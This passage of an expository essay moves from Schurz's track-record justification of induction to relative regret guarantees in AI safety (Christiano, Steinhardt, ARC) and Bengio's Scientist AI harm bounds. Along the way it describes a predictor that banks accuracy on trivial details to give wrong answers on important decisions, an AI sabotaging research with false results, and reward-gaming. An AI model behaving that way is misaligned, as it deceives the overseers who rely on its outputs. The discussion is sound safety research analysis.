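Some people also dispute a predictor's record. J. Brian Pitts argues that religious believers can appeal to the success of prophecy. In reply, Schurz agrees that a prophet with a good enough record would deserve the weight, but he objects that the reported successes rest on hearsay and wishful thinking and don't meet the standards of scientific observation. This leaves open what counts as a correctly recorded success, which people have to settle before they can score anyone.

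Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, asks which methods count as inductive. We need an answer before we can check induction's record, so we can't simply pick out the fields where predictions have worked and call the methods used there inductive. Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested borrowing John Norton's theory, in which good inductions depend on background facts about a particular field. Bakshi objects that this theory and Schurz's give different verdicts. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. Known facts about crystals made this a good inference by Norton's standard, although her method had no long record of success.

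Sterkenburg treats the scientific method as a single strategy without defining it, since most people can distinguish it from astrology. Schurz also holds that his account doesn't need a sharp definition of an inductive method. That seems right for choosing among forecasts, because the theorem applies to particular forecasters whether or not we call them inductive. But Bakshi's objection is a problem for the larger claim that the track record vindicates induction as a whole.

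### Only for now?

Sterkenburg argues that the first two steps, if they work, justify following science only for now. A rival could overtake it, and the optimal method would then favour the rival. The argument also gives no reason to assume that the world is one where induction works well. Igor Douven used computer simulations of how learning methods evolve to explain why induction has been so successful. In *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, Sterkenburg (2021) replies that the simulations already assume an environment where induction works well.

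In his 2024 article, Schurz divides the "for now" objection into two. He accepts that the justification depends on present evidence and that later evidence may overturn it, as with any scientific theory. He is more concerned by the objection that the justification covers only the next event. If so, it wouldn't support a forecast for a day fifty years away, or any general claim about the weather.

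His answer is to hold contests over longer intervals. Methods can "predict" past events that their designers didn't use, such as ice ages, which occurred roughly 100,000 years apart. He then checks whether the weighted forecasts are exchangeable, meaning they depend on how often something has happened and not on when. If seven of the last ten days were wet, an exchangeable forecaster gives the same probability of rain whichever seven they were, and the same probability for a day next year as for tomorrow.

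The pool must also contain methods that would reveal a change. Suppose the probability of a tornado will jump from 10% to 90% in fifty rounds. The straight rule will do badly on distant forecasts, and a method that always gives a high probability will do well. The weighted forecasts for the near and distant future will differ, so they won't be exchangeable. Schurz thinks that if the forecasts stay approximately exchangeable over many varied contests, we are entitled to believe that the pattern holds over the time spans we can test.

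Contests between methods take longer to settle than Schurz calculates. His example has 100 methods and an event with a true probability of 70%. One method is the straight rule, and a rival matches it in 60% of rounds but is off by 20 percentage points in the other 40%. Schurz calculates that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule has more than 11,000 times the rival's weight. However, his proof contains an algebra error. On the Brier score, an error of 0.2 adds 0.2 squared, or 0.04, to the expected loss, but Schurz uses 0.124. With the correct value, the ratio after 1,000 rounds is about 18, and it takes more than 9,000 rounds to reach 11,000.

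Long-range forecasts rarely offer that many rounds. A thousand years of records contain only 20 separate fifty-year intervals. With ten methods, Schurz's formula then limits average regret to 0.60, while always predicting 50% limits it to 0.25 on the Brier score. His reply therefore works best for events that people can score often, unlike his example of ice ages.

Schurz thinks the record can support the claim that ravens will be black for the foreseeable future, but he doesn't claim to have justified laws that hold for all time. He thinks the claim that salt always dissolves in water requires an inference to the best explanation, namely that some physical necessity lies behind the observations. Whether such inferences are sound is a separate dispute.

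### Does science inherit the justification?

The philosopher Leah Henderson argues that Sterkenburg's version of the argument doesn't justify science even "for now". Meta-induction and science are different methods, and the theorem covers only meta-induction. The argument extends the justification to science by relying on the two methods giving nearly the same forecast today. But a coin toss can also agree with a careful scientific forecast, and that agreement wouldn't justify tossing coins, because we normally expect a justification to rule out being right by luck.

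Henderson accepts that agreement between two methods could transfer a justification from one to the other if we had good reason to expect them to agree, for instance because one was a rougher version of the other. She doesn't think this applies to meta-induction and science. Meta-induction succeeds by using whatever has worked, whereas science succeeds, when it does, because the world has regularities that scientists can find. A justification for science might therefore support meta-induction, but not the other way round.

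The weighted forecast is close to the scientific one because of science's record, so their agreement isn't luck. But the reason to follow science still comes entirely from the weights, and if a rival gained most of the weight, it would become a reason to follow the rival instead. Henderson seems right that the argument doesn't justify science as a method. This matters less to someone who only wants to know which forecast to use now, because she can follow the weighted average directly and will end up very close to the scientific forecast.

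### Rivals with the same record

Bakshi's second problem affects this morning's forecast too. The weather service could have a twin that has copied all its forecasts until today and will reverse them from tomorrow. If the service gives 80% for tomorrow, the twin gives 20%. Their records are identical, so they have equal weights, and if they are the only methods in the pool, the weighted forecast is 50%. Nelson Goodman made this kind of case famous in the philosophy of induction. Bakshi concludes that the record can't single out induction even for now, because some rival has always done equally well and is about to diverge.

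Schurz had already discussed such methods in his 2023 article, in reply to Tomoji Shogenji. He first answers that his empirical claim is about methods people have actually used, and nobody has used the twin. He agrees that this doesn't settle the matter, because someone could add the twin to the pool and work out what its record would have been.

Shogenji proposed adding many twins, each reversing on a different day. With a hundred of them, only one would disagree with the service tomorrow, and the weighted forecast would be 79%. Schurz rejects this because it works only for twins that switch once. If we allow methods that switch any number of times, as many will disagree with the service tomorrow as agree with it.

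His own solution is to keep records only for the basic methods, which here are the service and its reverse. He cites a theorem that a learner who does this can still compete with every method that switches between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the weather started to follow the reversed forecasts, the learner would adapt.

This is a good answer to the worry that a twin might do much better over a long period, but we can't use it to decide what to forecast tomorrow. Changing a single forecast can raise total Brier loss by at most 1, which barely changes an average over thousands of rounds. A learner that forecasts 20% tomorrow and follows the usual rule afterwards therefore has nearly the same guarantee as one that forecasts 80%.

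In his 2019 book, Schurz also suggested leaving out twins because they are more complicated than ordinary methods. Bakshi objects that excluding complicated methods from the start assumes they won't be right, which is the kind of assumption about the world that the argument was supposed to avoid. Nearly everyone would make that assumption, and it's probably a good one, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The choice between the service and its twin therefore depends on a judgement about which methods belong in the pool.

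### Acting on a forecast and believing it

Schurz himself distinguishes justification for using a method from justification for believing its predictions. The best available method for yes-or-no questions may be only slightly better than guessing. He thinks a sensible person would still use it, but would suspend judgement on whether each prediction is true.

Schurz takes a different view of probabilities. Someone who has to act can't avoid behaving as if rain had some probability. If the weighted forecast is the best available guide, she should behave as if it were correct, and he argues that consistency then requires her to adopt it as her own degree of belief. This requirement doesn't extend to the theory behind a forecast. Someone who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's position can accept the prediction without believing that gravitational forces exist.

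The step from action to belief is weakest when all the methods have done badly. In the dry week from the rain example, Ana and Ben both said 90% for Friday, so any weighted average of the two was also 90%. By Thursday night, Ana's total Brier score was 1.98 and Ben's was 2.06, while a forecaster who said 50% every day would have scored 1.00. Schurz would encourage a farmer who noticed this to add that forecaster to the pool, but until the farmer did so, he would still be using 90% if he followed the argument.

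Schurz believes that a record can also justify an estimate of a method's reliability, if the method's success rate has been stable in the way his contests test for. That estimate would be a reason to believe something about the forecast itself, but the records of two forecasters over four days can't provide the evidence for it.

If the rest of the argument is sound, the farmer may believe on Friday morning that the weighted average has not done much worse than the better of Ana and Ben. If he has to decide at once and has no other information, he may plan for rain. He isn't entitled to believe that rain is likely in any sense beyond how he must act. If he can easily wait until noon and look at the sky, he doesn't have to act on the forecast, and the argument gives him no reason to.

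## The view that safe AI can be built on a relative guarantee

Schurz's argument helps someone who has to act on one forecast today. An engineer who builds a larger system on a predictor needs to know how it will perform over thousands of predictions, many in conditions nobody has seen yet. In the 2015 Arbital essay that compares batch and online guarantees, Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that an online guarantee was the best description he knew of what such an engineer could count on.

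### What "a good predictor" should mean

Many plans for safe AI assume we already have a very good predictor and explain how to use it to build, say, a trustworthy assistant. People can try such a plan once the predictor exists, but until then they have to reason from a description of the predictor, and "predicts well" is too vague to prove anything with.

Christiano makes the guarantee precise by naming a comparison class. For example, he would call a predictor superhuman if it does as well as the best strategy any living human could use. The class can include predictors that learn. A person who has seen a billion photographs, but been told what is in only a few thousand, will use the unlabelled ones to make sense of the labelled ones. An AI that predicts as well as she does must do something equally effective.

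Prediction is a convenient starting point because the learner can use the outcome to score every rival, including those whose advice it ignored, so regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals. A doctor choosing among 1,000 treatments, by contrast, learns only what the chosen one did. If only one treatment works, she may have to try nearly all of them, so her regret can grow in proportion to the number of options. Christiano also warns that an online guarantee is a crude description even of algorithms designed to have one.

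### Guarantees without a model of the data

A year earlier, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had defended online learning for a different reason. He was answering the objection that non-Bayesian methods give guarantees only if their model of the data is correct or the data points are independent. He gave the counterexample of a bettor who knows nothing about horses but sees other people's bets before each race. Suppose she has a billion advisers and can lose between $0 and $1 per race. The limit for Hedge given earlier implies that over 10,000 races she will lose at most about 3 cents a race more than the best adviser, even if the races are rigged.

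Steinhardt argued that a relative guarantee makes the assumptions unusually clear. The bettor assumes that at least one adviser has a low error rate, and the theorem guarantees that her own error rate will be only slightly higher. A Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior (the starting probabilities) and concludes that no other method will do better on average. Steinhardt thought the Bayesian assumption was rarely true and often hard to interpret.

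Including every possible adviser doesn't remove the need for the online assumption. If the advisers on a series of yes-or-no questions include one for every possible sequence of answers, one of them will answer every question correctly. But the number of advisers then doubles with each question, which makes the limit on regret useless, as happened with Schurz's growing pools. Steinhardt accepted that useful guarantees need some assumption about structure, which is made in choosing the comparison class.

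Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked how online learning would handle an AI that produces smiles by making people happy until it becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. Steinhardt suggested giving the AI the option to consult its programmers at every step, for a small fixed penalty. The AI would consult them while it was uncertain and gradually come to act on its own. This was only a sketch, and it still needed a limit on the regret from all the other actions.

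Chris Stucchio, who writes about statistics, objected that this kind of problem is game theory rather than statistics because there are no probabilities to estimate. He discussed a gambler who chooses among slot machines while an all-knowing opponent sets the payouts. He also finds the opponent odd, since it can foresee the gambler's plans but not the output of her random number generator. Real conditions usually change for reasons unrelated to the person making the choices, as when people stop clicking on an advertisement because fashions change.

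The label doesn't affect the proof, and a guarantee that holds against a hostile opponent also holds when nothing is working against the predictor. But Stucchio has a point that someone who knows how fashions change can do better by modelling those changes, because a worst-case guarantee makes no use of that knowledge.

### A predictor that banks its advantage

Online guarantees hold even when the data is adversarial, but they offer much less protection against an adversarial or badly designed predictor, as Christiano showed with a counterexample to his own proposal.

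Suppose an AI in a medicine factory makes eleven predictions a day for 100 days. Ten are about trivial details that look like coin tosses to a human, such as whether the last digit of a sensor reading will be odd. The eleventh is about whether that day's batch is contaminated.

| | Errors on 1,000 trivial details | Errors on 100 batches | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 500 | 5 | 505 |
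| AI | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Human who consults the AI | 300 | 5 | 305 |

The AI has found a pattern in the trivial sensor readings and predicts 70% of them correctly, but it is wrong about every batch. It still makes 105 fewer errors than the best human, so it satisfies any guarantee that it will do about as well as humans. An AI that predicted only 60% of the readings correctly could also make fewer errors than the best human while being wrong about every batch.

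Christiano describes the strategy as a system of points. The predictor earns a point whenever it correctly predicts a detail that humans can't, and uses a point to give a completely wrong answer when somebody relies on it for an important decision. If it can earn more points than there are important decisions, it can give a completely wrong answer for every one of those decisions.

The number of trivial details an AI must predict correctly to offset one wrong answer depends on the loss function. A human who says 50% for each detail has a Brier score of 0.25 on it, so four details predicted correctly with certainty offset one wrong answer given with certainty. With log loss, about ten such details offset a wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence.

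Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural. A deliberate version would be, but a milder one could arise by accident. If developers train a predictor to reduce its total loss, and trivial questions greatly outnumber important ones, most of the improvement may come from the trivial ones.

One remedy would be to score only the contamination forecasts, but someone would then have to decide in advance which questions matter, and there may be few of them. With 1,000 experts and 100 rounds, Hedge's limit is 18.6 errors more than the best expert makes, so a learner could expect to be wrong about nearly 24 batches when the best expert is wrong about five.

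### Comparing a predictor with modified versions of itself

Christiano's repair is based on the last row of the table, where a human who can consult the AI copies its answers about the sensor and uses her own judgement about contamination. She makes 95 fewer errors than the AI alone. Christiano therefore proposes a comparison class of simple modifications of the predictor. It might contain every strategy a human could carry out with the predictor's help, or every linear formula that includes the predictor's output as an input.

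Suppose the AI's regret against the human who consults it is at most 20. The AI and the human make the same errors on trivial details, so those errors cancel. The AI can then be wrong about at most 25 batches, no matter how well it predicts the sensor.

Christiano called this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least", but didn't explain why. One likely reason is that nobody has defined which modifications count as simple. Each modification added to the class rules out a particular kind of foolish behaviour, and someone has to think of that behaviour first. The rivals also change whenever the predictor does, so it is harder to say in advance what standard the predictor will meet.

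The repair also depends on the human knowing which questions are important and being good at answering them. If she would be wrong about half of the 100 batches, the AI may be wrong about 70 of them without breaking the guarantee.

### From subtasks to whole tasks

Christiano hoped to use online guarantees in a training scheme called iterated amplification. If A is the current model, Amplify(A) is a slower system that divides a task into subtasks, runs A on each and combines the answers. Developers then train A to do directly what Amplify(A) does, and repeat the process with the improved model.

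In a later exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Christiano explained what the guarantee would contribute. His argument has four steps.

1. If Amplify works as intended, Amplify(A) can complete a task that is "not too hard" as long as A solves certain subtasks, which are not too hard either.
2. Some model in the comparison class solves those subtasks well on average. This is roughly what "not too hard" means.
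3. Developers keep running Amplify(A) on the task and training A on the subtasks that come up. By the online guarantee, A eventually does almost as well on average as the model in step 2.
4. Amplify(A) therefore succeeds at the whole task on average.

The tasks may change along the way, provided that a single model does well on the subtasks throughout.

Suppose each task has 50 subtasks, the model in step 2 gets 0.1% of them wrong, and A's regret adds another 0.1%. A then makes 0.1 errors per task on average, so at least 90% of tasks contain no errors. With 1,000 subtasks, A would average two errors per task, and every task could contain at least one. For large tasks, Amplify must therefore tolerate some wrong answers.

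Training A also requires a way to score its answers. Christiano's plan is for Amplify(A) to score a random sample of them. Sampling saves effort but weakens the guarantee. If Amplify(A) scores one answer in 100, the limit on A's total regret is 100 times larger. The scores are also only as good as Amplify(A)'s judgement.

The task that Christiano and Wei Dai were discussing was to search for inputs that would make another model, B, behave dangerously. If Amplify(A) fails at 10% of these searches, 10% of the tests are wasted, but this doesn't mean that B is dangerous on 10% of inputs. Developers can repeat the search many times. Christiano hoped in this way to turn good average performance at testing into protection against B's worst behaviour. (Wei Dai's reply, that the failures a guarantee allows could all come after deployment, belongs to the section on good averages.)

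Wei Dai also pointed out that people care how well predictions match reality. A limit on regret is useful only if some predictor in the class matches reality well. Christiano agreed that he needed a separate argument that the class contains one.

### Unaligned AI as the rival to match

In that argument, the rival is instead the unaligned AI that others could build with similar techniques. Christiano wants aligned AI, which acts in line with human interests, to perform nearly as well. He wrote in 2018 that the further it falls short, the more pressure everyone is under to give up on it and risk using unaligned AI.

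The benchmark also helps him defend step 2. If machine learning is good enough to do something with a large effect on the world, and the subtasks needed to do it safely aren't much harder, some model should be able to learn those subtasks too. If machine learning isn't good enough, unaligned AI can't have that effect either. Some subtasks stay just as difficult as models become more sophisticated, and developers can test in advance whether current models can do them.

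Most of the argument depends on the words "much harder". A model that can design a computer chip may not notice a flaw that another model has hidden in a chip design. Someone has to show that checking a chip is about as easy as designing one, and Christiano did not expect such arguments to be very formal.

When conditions change, an aligned AI may do worse until developers retrain it, but Christiano notes that its unaligned competitors will generally have the same problem. However, an unaligned AI can learn directly from what happens in the world, while an aligned one may have to wait for human feedback. Christiano thought it more likely than not that developers could reduce people's role to answering small questions or remove it altogether, assuming that iterated amplification works at all.

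### When no single decision matters much

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) restricts the problem to situations in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. If an AI starts to behave badly, people can collect more data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Things could still go wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

The AI is now compared with an aligned version of itself. Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter if the AI is aligned from then on, and let k be the number of decisions it makes before developers can train it on the results. The goal is for the total value of the outcome over T decisions to be within a constant times ρk√T of what the aligned version would achieve.

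Suppose the constant is 1, a decision can matter by at most $100, and retraining takes ten decisions. Over a million decisions, the AI may fall $1 million behind its aligned version, an average of $1 per decision. If retraining takes 1,000 decisions instead, the allowance rises to $100 per decision. That is the most any decision can matter, so the AI would meet the goal however badly it decided. The allowance would fall to $10 per decision only over 100 million decisions.

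To see how regret comes in, imagine letting the actual AI make the first few decisions and its aligned version make the rest. Each time we give the actual AI one more decision, the value of the outcome changes by the difference between the two versions' choices at that point. These differences add up to the AI's total shortfall, which is its regret. If developers could score each decision perfectly, they could use a standard online learning method to limit the sum. (They often can't, because some results take years to appear, a problem for the section on unchecked answers.)

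The standard proof assumes a fixed rival and a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped, so a learner that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. Christiano thinks similar methods can handle a rival that is a modified version of the AI, as in the factory example. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but he expects a similar limit to hold for them in practice, because difficulties in training should affect aligned and unaligned models alike. The relevant comparison is between the AI and the best model that training can find.

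Christiano wrote that the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with this picture. The expectation is reasonable, but it depends on neural networks continuing to behave as they have so far, so it is no longer a guarantee in the sense of the earlier sections.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply the low-stakes idea to an AI that does research inside an AI company. They consider the risk that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the AI answers questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a report before developers reset the data centre.

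Developers would first train the AI through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge's decisions determine their rewards. If honesty is the winning strategy and training finds it, only a small fraction of answers will be wrong. Continued training during deployment then keeps that fraction from growing. This plan relies less on the regret bound than Christiano's 2015 essay does, because the bound only preserves the honesty that debate has to establish.

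Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way. Training won't find the best strategies if the AI avoids ones that would earn it more reward, and nobody knows how to make sure it isn't doing this. The sketch also needs human judgements reliable enough to train on, and a form of debate in which a false argument can't succeed merely because its flaw is too hard to find.

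Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is working towards a different relative standard. Its researchers want to estimate a neural network's average behaviour from its internal workings, at least as accurately as they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. They try never to assume that the network's unobserved behaviour resembles what they have observed.

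A problem about prime factors illustrates the difference. Score each whole number up to about a billion as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimated overall average of 0.04. An estimator of the kind ARC wants adds up the 1,000 known scores and assumes that the rest average zero, which gives about 0.00000004.

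ARC hopes to use a similar approach to estimate how often an AI would cause a catastrophe without waiting to see one. Its method already beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Training adds structure that can make such estimates wrong, and the researchers don't yet fully understand how to correct for it in any non-trivial case. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, November 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

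## The view that safety needs a claim about the truth

A relative guarantee covers only the outcomes on which people have scored the predictor and its rivals, and these may not include the outcomes that matter most for safety. Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes running the reactor hotter than its operators ever have. Two theories may have forecast the plant's behavior equally well on every past day and still disagree about what the extra heat would do. The operators can't use a limit on past regret to decide which theory to believe.

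Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and later founded the safety nonprofit LawZero, argues that a predictor should estimate what is true. People could then use its estimates to block actions that are too risky. He and his co-authors have made this case in two main papers. The first bounds the risk of an action, and the second describes how to train a suitable predictor.

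### The most worried member of the committee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people with different theories about the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts of harm, it may approve something dangerous when the member with the correct theory is in the minority. It could instead adopt the highest forecast. The true risk can't be higher than that, because the correct member's forecast is among those considered.

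In practice, some theories fit the data better than others, and a committee of every conceivable theory would always include one that predicts disaster. The committee therefore needs a rule that excludes implausible theories but keeps the true one. Plausibility can be measured by a theory's posterior, which is its probability after Bayes' rule has updated its prior on the data.

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the true theory starts with more than zero weight, and no two theories make identical predictions, then the true theory's posterior eventually becomes the largest and stays the largest. From then on, a safe estimate of the probability of harm is available. Each theory's posterior is multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts, and the estimate is the harm probability of the theory with the largest product. This estimate is never below the true theory's,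 because a rival with a smaller posterior can have a larger product only by predicting more harm.

The proof doesn't establish when the true theory will take the lead. Observations from a working plant also aren't independent, since today's pressure depends on yesterday's and on what the AI did. With dependent data, the true theory may never take the lead. For example, if two theories disagree only about the first day, no later observation can separate them.

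### How far the true theory can fall

For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, no matter how much data arrives. The designer chooses δ, the chance of failure they accept.

Suppose the plant's operator has three theories about the cooling system. They differ in how often they predict a pressure warning and in the probability they assign to extra heat causing an accident.

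| The cooling system is | Prior | Chance of a warning each day | Chance that extra heat causes an accident | Posterior after 3 warnings in 20 days | Posterior after 7 warnings in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 10% | 0.1% | 62.4% | 88.9% |
| Worn | 30% | 20% | 2% | 33.7% | 11.1% |
| Failing | 10% | 30% | 40% | 3.9% | 0.05% |

A true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall far, because 1 divided by that posterior never rises on average. Suppose the system really is failing and the theory that it is failing has a posterior of 10%, so this number starts at 10. On the first day, there is a 30% chance of a warning, which would raise the posterior to 20% and lower the number to 5. There is a 70% chance of no warning, which would lower the posterior to 8.2% and raise the number to 12.14. The average is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 12.14, which is 10 again.

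The paper compares the number to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy now, sell at that point and expect to make money. So the chance is at most 5%. A twentyfold rise in the number means that the posterior has fallen to a twentieth of the prior. With δ at 5%, if the failing theory is true, its posterior therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.5% forever. The days in this example are independent, but the proof doesn't require independence.

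The earlier limit on regret restricts how far a mixture can fall behind an expert under log loss, while this result restricts how far it can get ahead. Unlike the earlier limit, this one requires realizability, the assumption that one of the experts is the truth. The mixture then has at most a 5% chance of ever getting more than ln 20 (about 3.0) ahead of that expert.

### From plausible theories to a limit on harm

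One way to bound the probability of harm is to rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest probability of harm under any kept theory is then at least as high as the true probability.

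The operator doesn't know which theory is true, so she has to allow for the one with the lowest prior, 10%. With δ at 5%, α must be below 0.5%. After 20 days, the failing theory is still on the list, and the upper bound on the risk of an accident is 40%. After 60 days, the theory is off the list and the bound is 2%. If she refuses anything with a bound above 5%, she has to refuse the extra heat on day 20 but can allow it on day 60.

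Averaging the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by their posteriors, gives a risk of 2.3% on day 20, so she would have allowed the extra heat then. That average is the right estimate if her priors are sound. The pessimistic limit depends less on the priors because it holds whichever of the three theories is true. A simpler limit in the paper doesn't use the list. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior. With 10% as that prior, it gives 313% on day 20 and 44% on day 60, which is loose enough to justify using the list.

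### Ten slot machines that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulation. In each episode, an agent faces ten slot machines and plays up to 25 times. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A machine's average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible list, and updates them after every payout.

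If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average payout of the best machine in a typical episode, so the search for reward leads towards danger, much as the search for profit can in a business. A guardrail blocks any machine whose estimated chance of exploding is above a set limit. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of the limit:

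- one that used the pessimistic list
- one that used the rule for independent data, although these data weren't independent
- one that averaged over the posterior
- one that cheated by using the true theory.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because small risks add up. An agent that plays 25 times with a 10% risk each time has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Explosions almost disappeared when the limit was low enough.

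The pessimistic guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like plain averaging, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions, sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the pessimistic list with a low α.

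The theorem covers only the cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it guarantees 95% reliability only if α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001. In a separate test, larger values of α led to overestimates of the risk more often than the theorem requires. But for machines with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave too low an estimate. So in this simulation the proof didn't yield a guardrail that was both guaranteed and useful, even though one of the agent's theories was always exactly right.

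### Learning from what people say without believing it

The harm bound assumes that somebody can compute a posterior over theories of the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might train a neural network to approximate one. Their Scientist AI Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might return 5% for the claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model instead learns the probability of the next word, and therefore what a person would probably write.

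Most training text consists of things people have said, and many of them are false. A processing step therefore rewrites the text. It states measurements, proved theorems and program outputs as plain facts, and turns nearly everything else into a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a true record that the Society made that claim.

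When the data include somebody's claim that X, the system has to assign a probability to X being true, as one possible explanation of the claim. It can also include other explanations, such as that the speaker was lying or belonged to a group with false beliefs. A single fact can explain many separate reports and measurements, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour true explanations. Users would then ask questions in the factual form, to learn whether X is true rather than what somebody would say about it.

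Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that such a system might withhold things it knows but wouldn't lie when it expressed high confidence, given enough data and computing. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.) When asked which part would be hardest, he named the risk that the statements the system uses as explanations would drift from their ordinary meanings. He thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

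### No reward for consequences

The second part of the design concerns what training rewards. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict his team's World Cup results. He can make sure he is right by predicting a loss and then throwing the game. A predictor rewarded for its future accuracy could have a similar incentive to influence events.

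Developers would therefore train the Scientist AI Predictor only on a fixed set of past data. Nothing that happens after its forecasts come out may affect how they adjust it or which version they keep, although they may add later observations to the data for a new training run. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, because this is a question about the world like any other. (Predictions that influence outcomes have a section of their own below.)

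Before an answer is released, separate code also has the Predictor estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of some harm that the designers have specified, compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that giving the user this estimate would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction.

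This guardrail uses the Predictor's overall estimate of harm, which averages over theories, together with a safety margin. The 2024 guardrail instead uses the forecast of the most pessimistic plausible theory. Averaging should make the new guardrail less cautious, but if the true theory has a small posterior, other theories can again outweigh it.

### Why a dangerous predictor would be improbable

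The exact posterior has no goals, but real training only approximates it. An imperfect network could make errors that happen to let something terrible past the guardrail. The main theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a network.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The proof has four steps.

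1. Group all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any group.
4. At every stage of training, the share of dangerous predictors in each group is then at most C × R. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the groups, so it is also at most C × R.

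If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This conclusion depends entirely on R and C, which nobody has measured.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them as safe. If 1% of predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

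Bengio and colleagues say that these numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence accounts for nearly all of the effect. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it underrate every kind of psychological harm, the share would be at least about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect an error that broad to raise the training loss, which would put the predictor in a different group. Because R is the largest share in any group, this helps only if harmless predictors greatly outnumber dangerous ones in the new group too. They acknowledge in an appendix that the estimate could fail if training barely penalises the errors that matter for harm.

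An example from Bengio's talk shows that rarity isn't enough by itself. He supposed that one move in 100 is good at each of about 100 turns in a game of Go, which gives a random player a 10^−200 chance of playing well throughout. Yet Go programs routinely learn to play well, because their training rewards winning. C must therefore be small as well.

Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the Predictor's training rewards progress towards a harmful outcome, so dangerous predictors could become more common only if danger happened to coincide with something that training does favour. The argument is reasonable for harms that require long and precise planning, but weaker for harms that could result from one simple bias, because training can produce such a bias by accident.

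Readers who doubt that C is small can rely on a limit result instead. With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But even the exact posterior might not be safe over a whole deployment. Suppose each answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, which the guardrail allows, and these effects multiply. After 1,000 answers, the odds would be about 21,000 times higher, and a one-in-a-million risk would become a 2% risk.

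### What the argument assumes

The theorem also defines danger in terms of the exact posterior, not what would happen in the world. The paper acknowledges that if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor can count as safe and still contribute to a disaster. Concluding that a predictor is safe in the world, and not only according to the posterior, requires the assumptions about truth in the first half of this table.

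| Assumption | Needed for | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| One of the hypotheses is correct and starts with more than zero weight | Truth | Argument only |
| The data reveal enough about the world, and nobody has selected them to mislead | Truth | Assumed |
| The causal laws behind past data also govern the future | Truth | Assumed |
| The processing step separates facts from claims correctly | Truth | Design requirement, with no finished algorithm |
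| Facts help to explain what people say, and the Predictor reads factual statements as people mean them | Truth | Indirect support from existing language models |
| Training gets close to the exact posterior on the questions people ask | Truth | Assumed, given enough computing |
| Training never rewards consequences | Safety | Design requirement that is hard to verify from behaviour |
| Training gives enough weight to questions about harm | Safety | Design requirement |
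| Saying nothing is the safe option | Safety | Depends on the use |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail throughout deployment | Safety | Assumed; developers must check it for each use |
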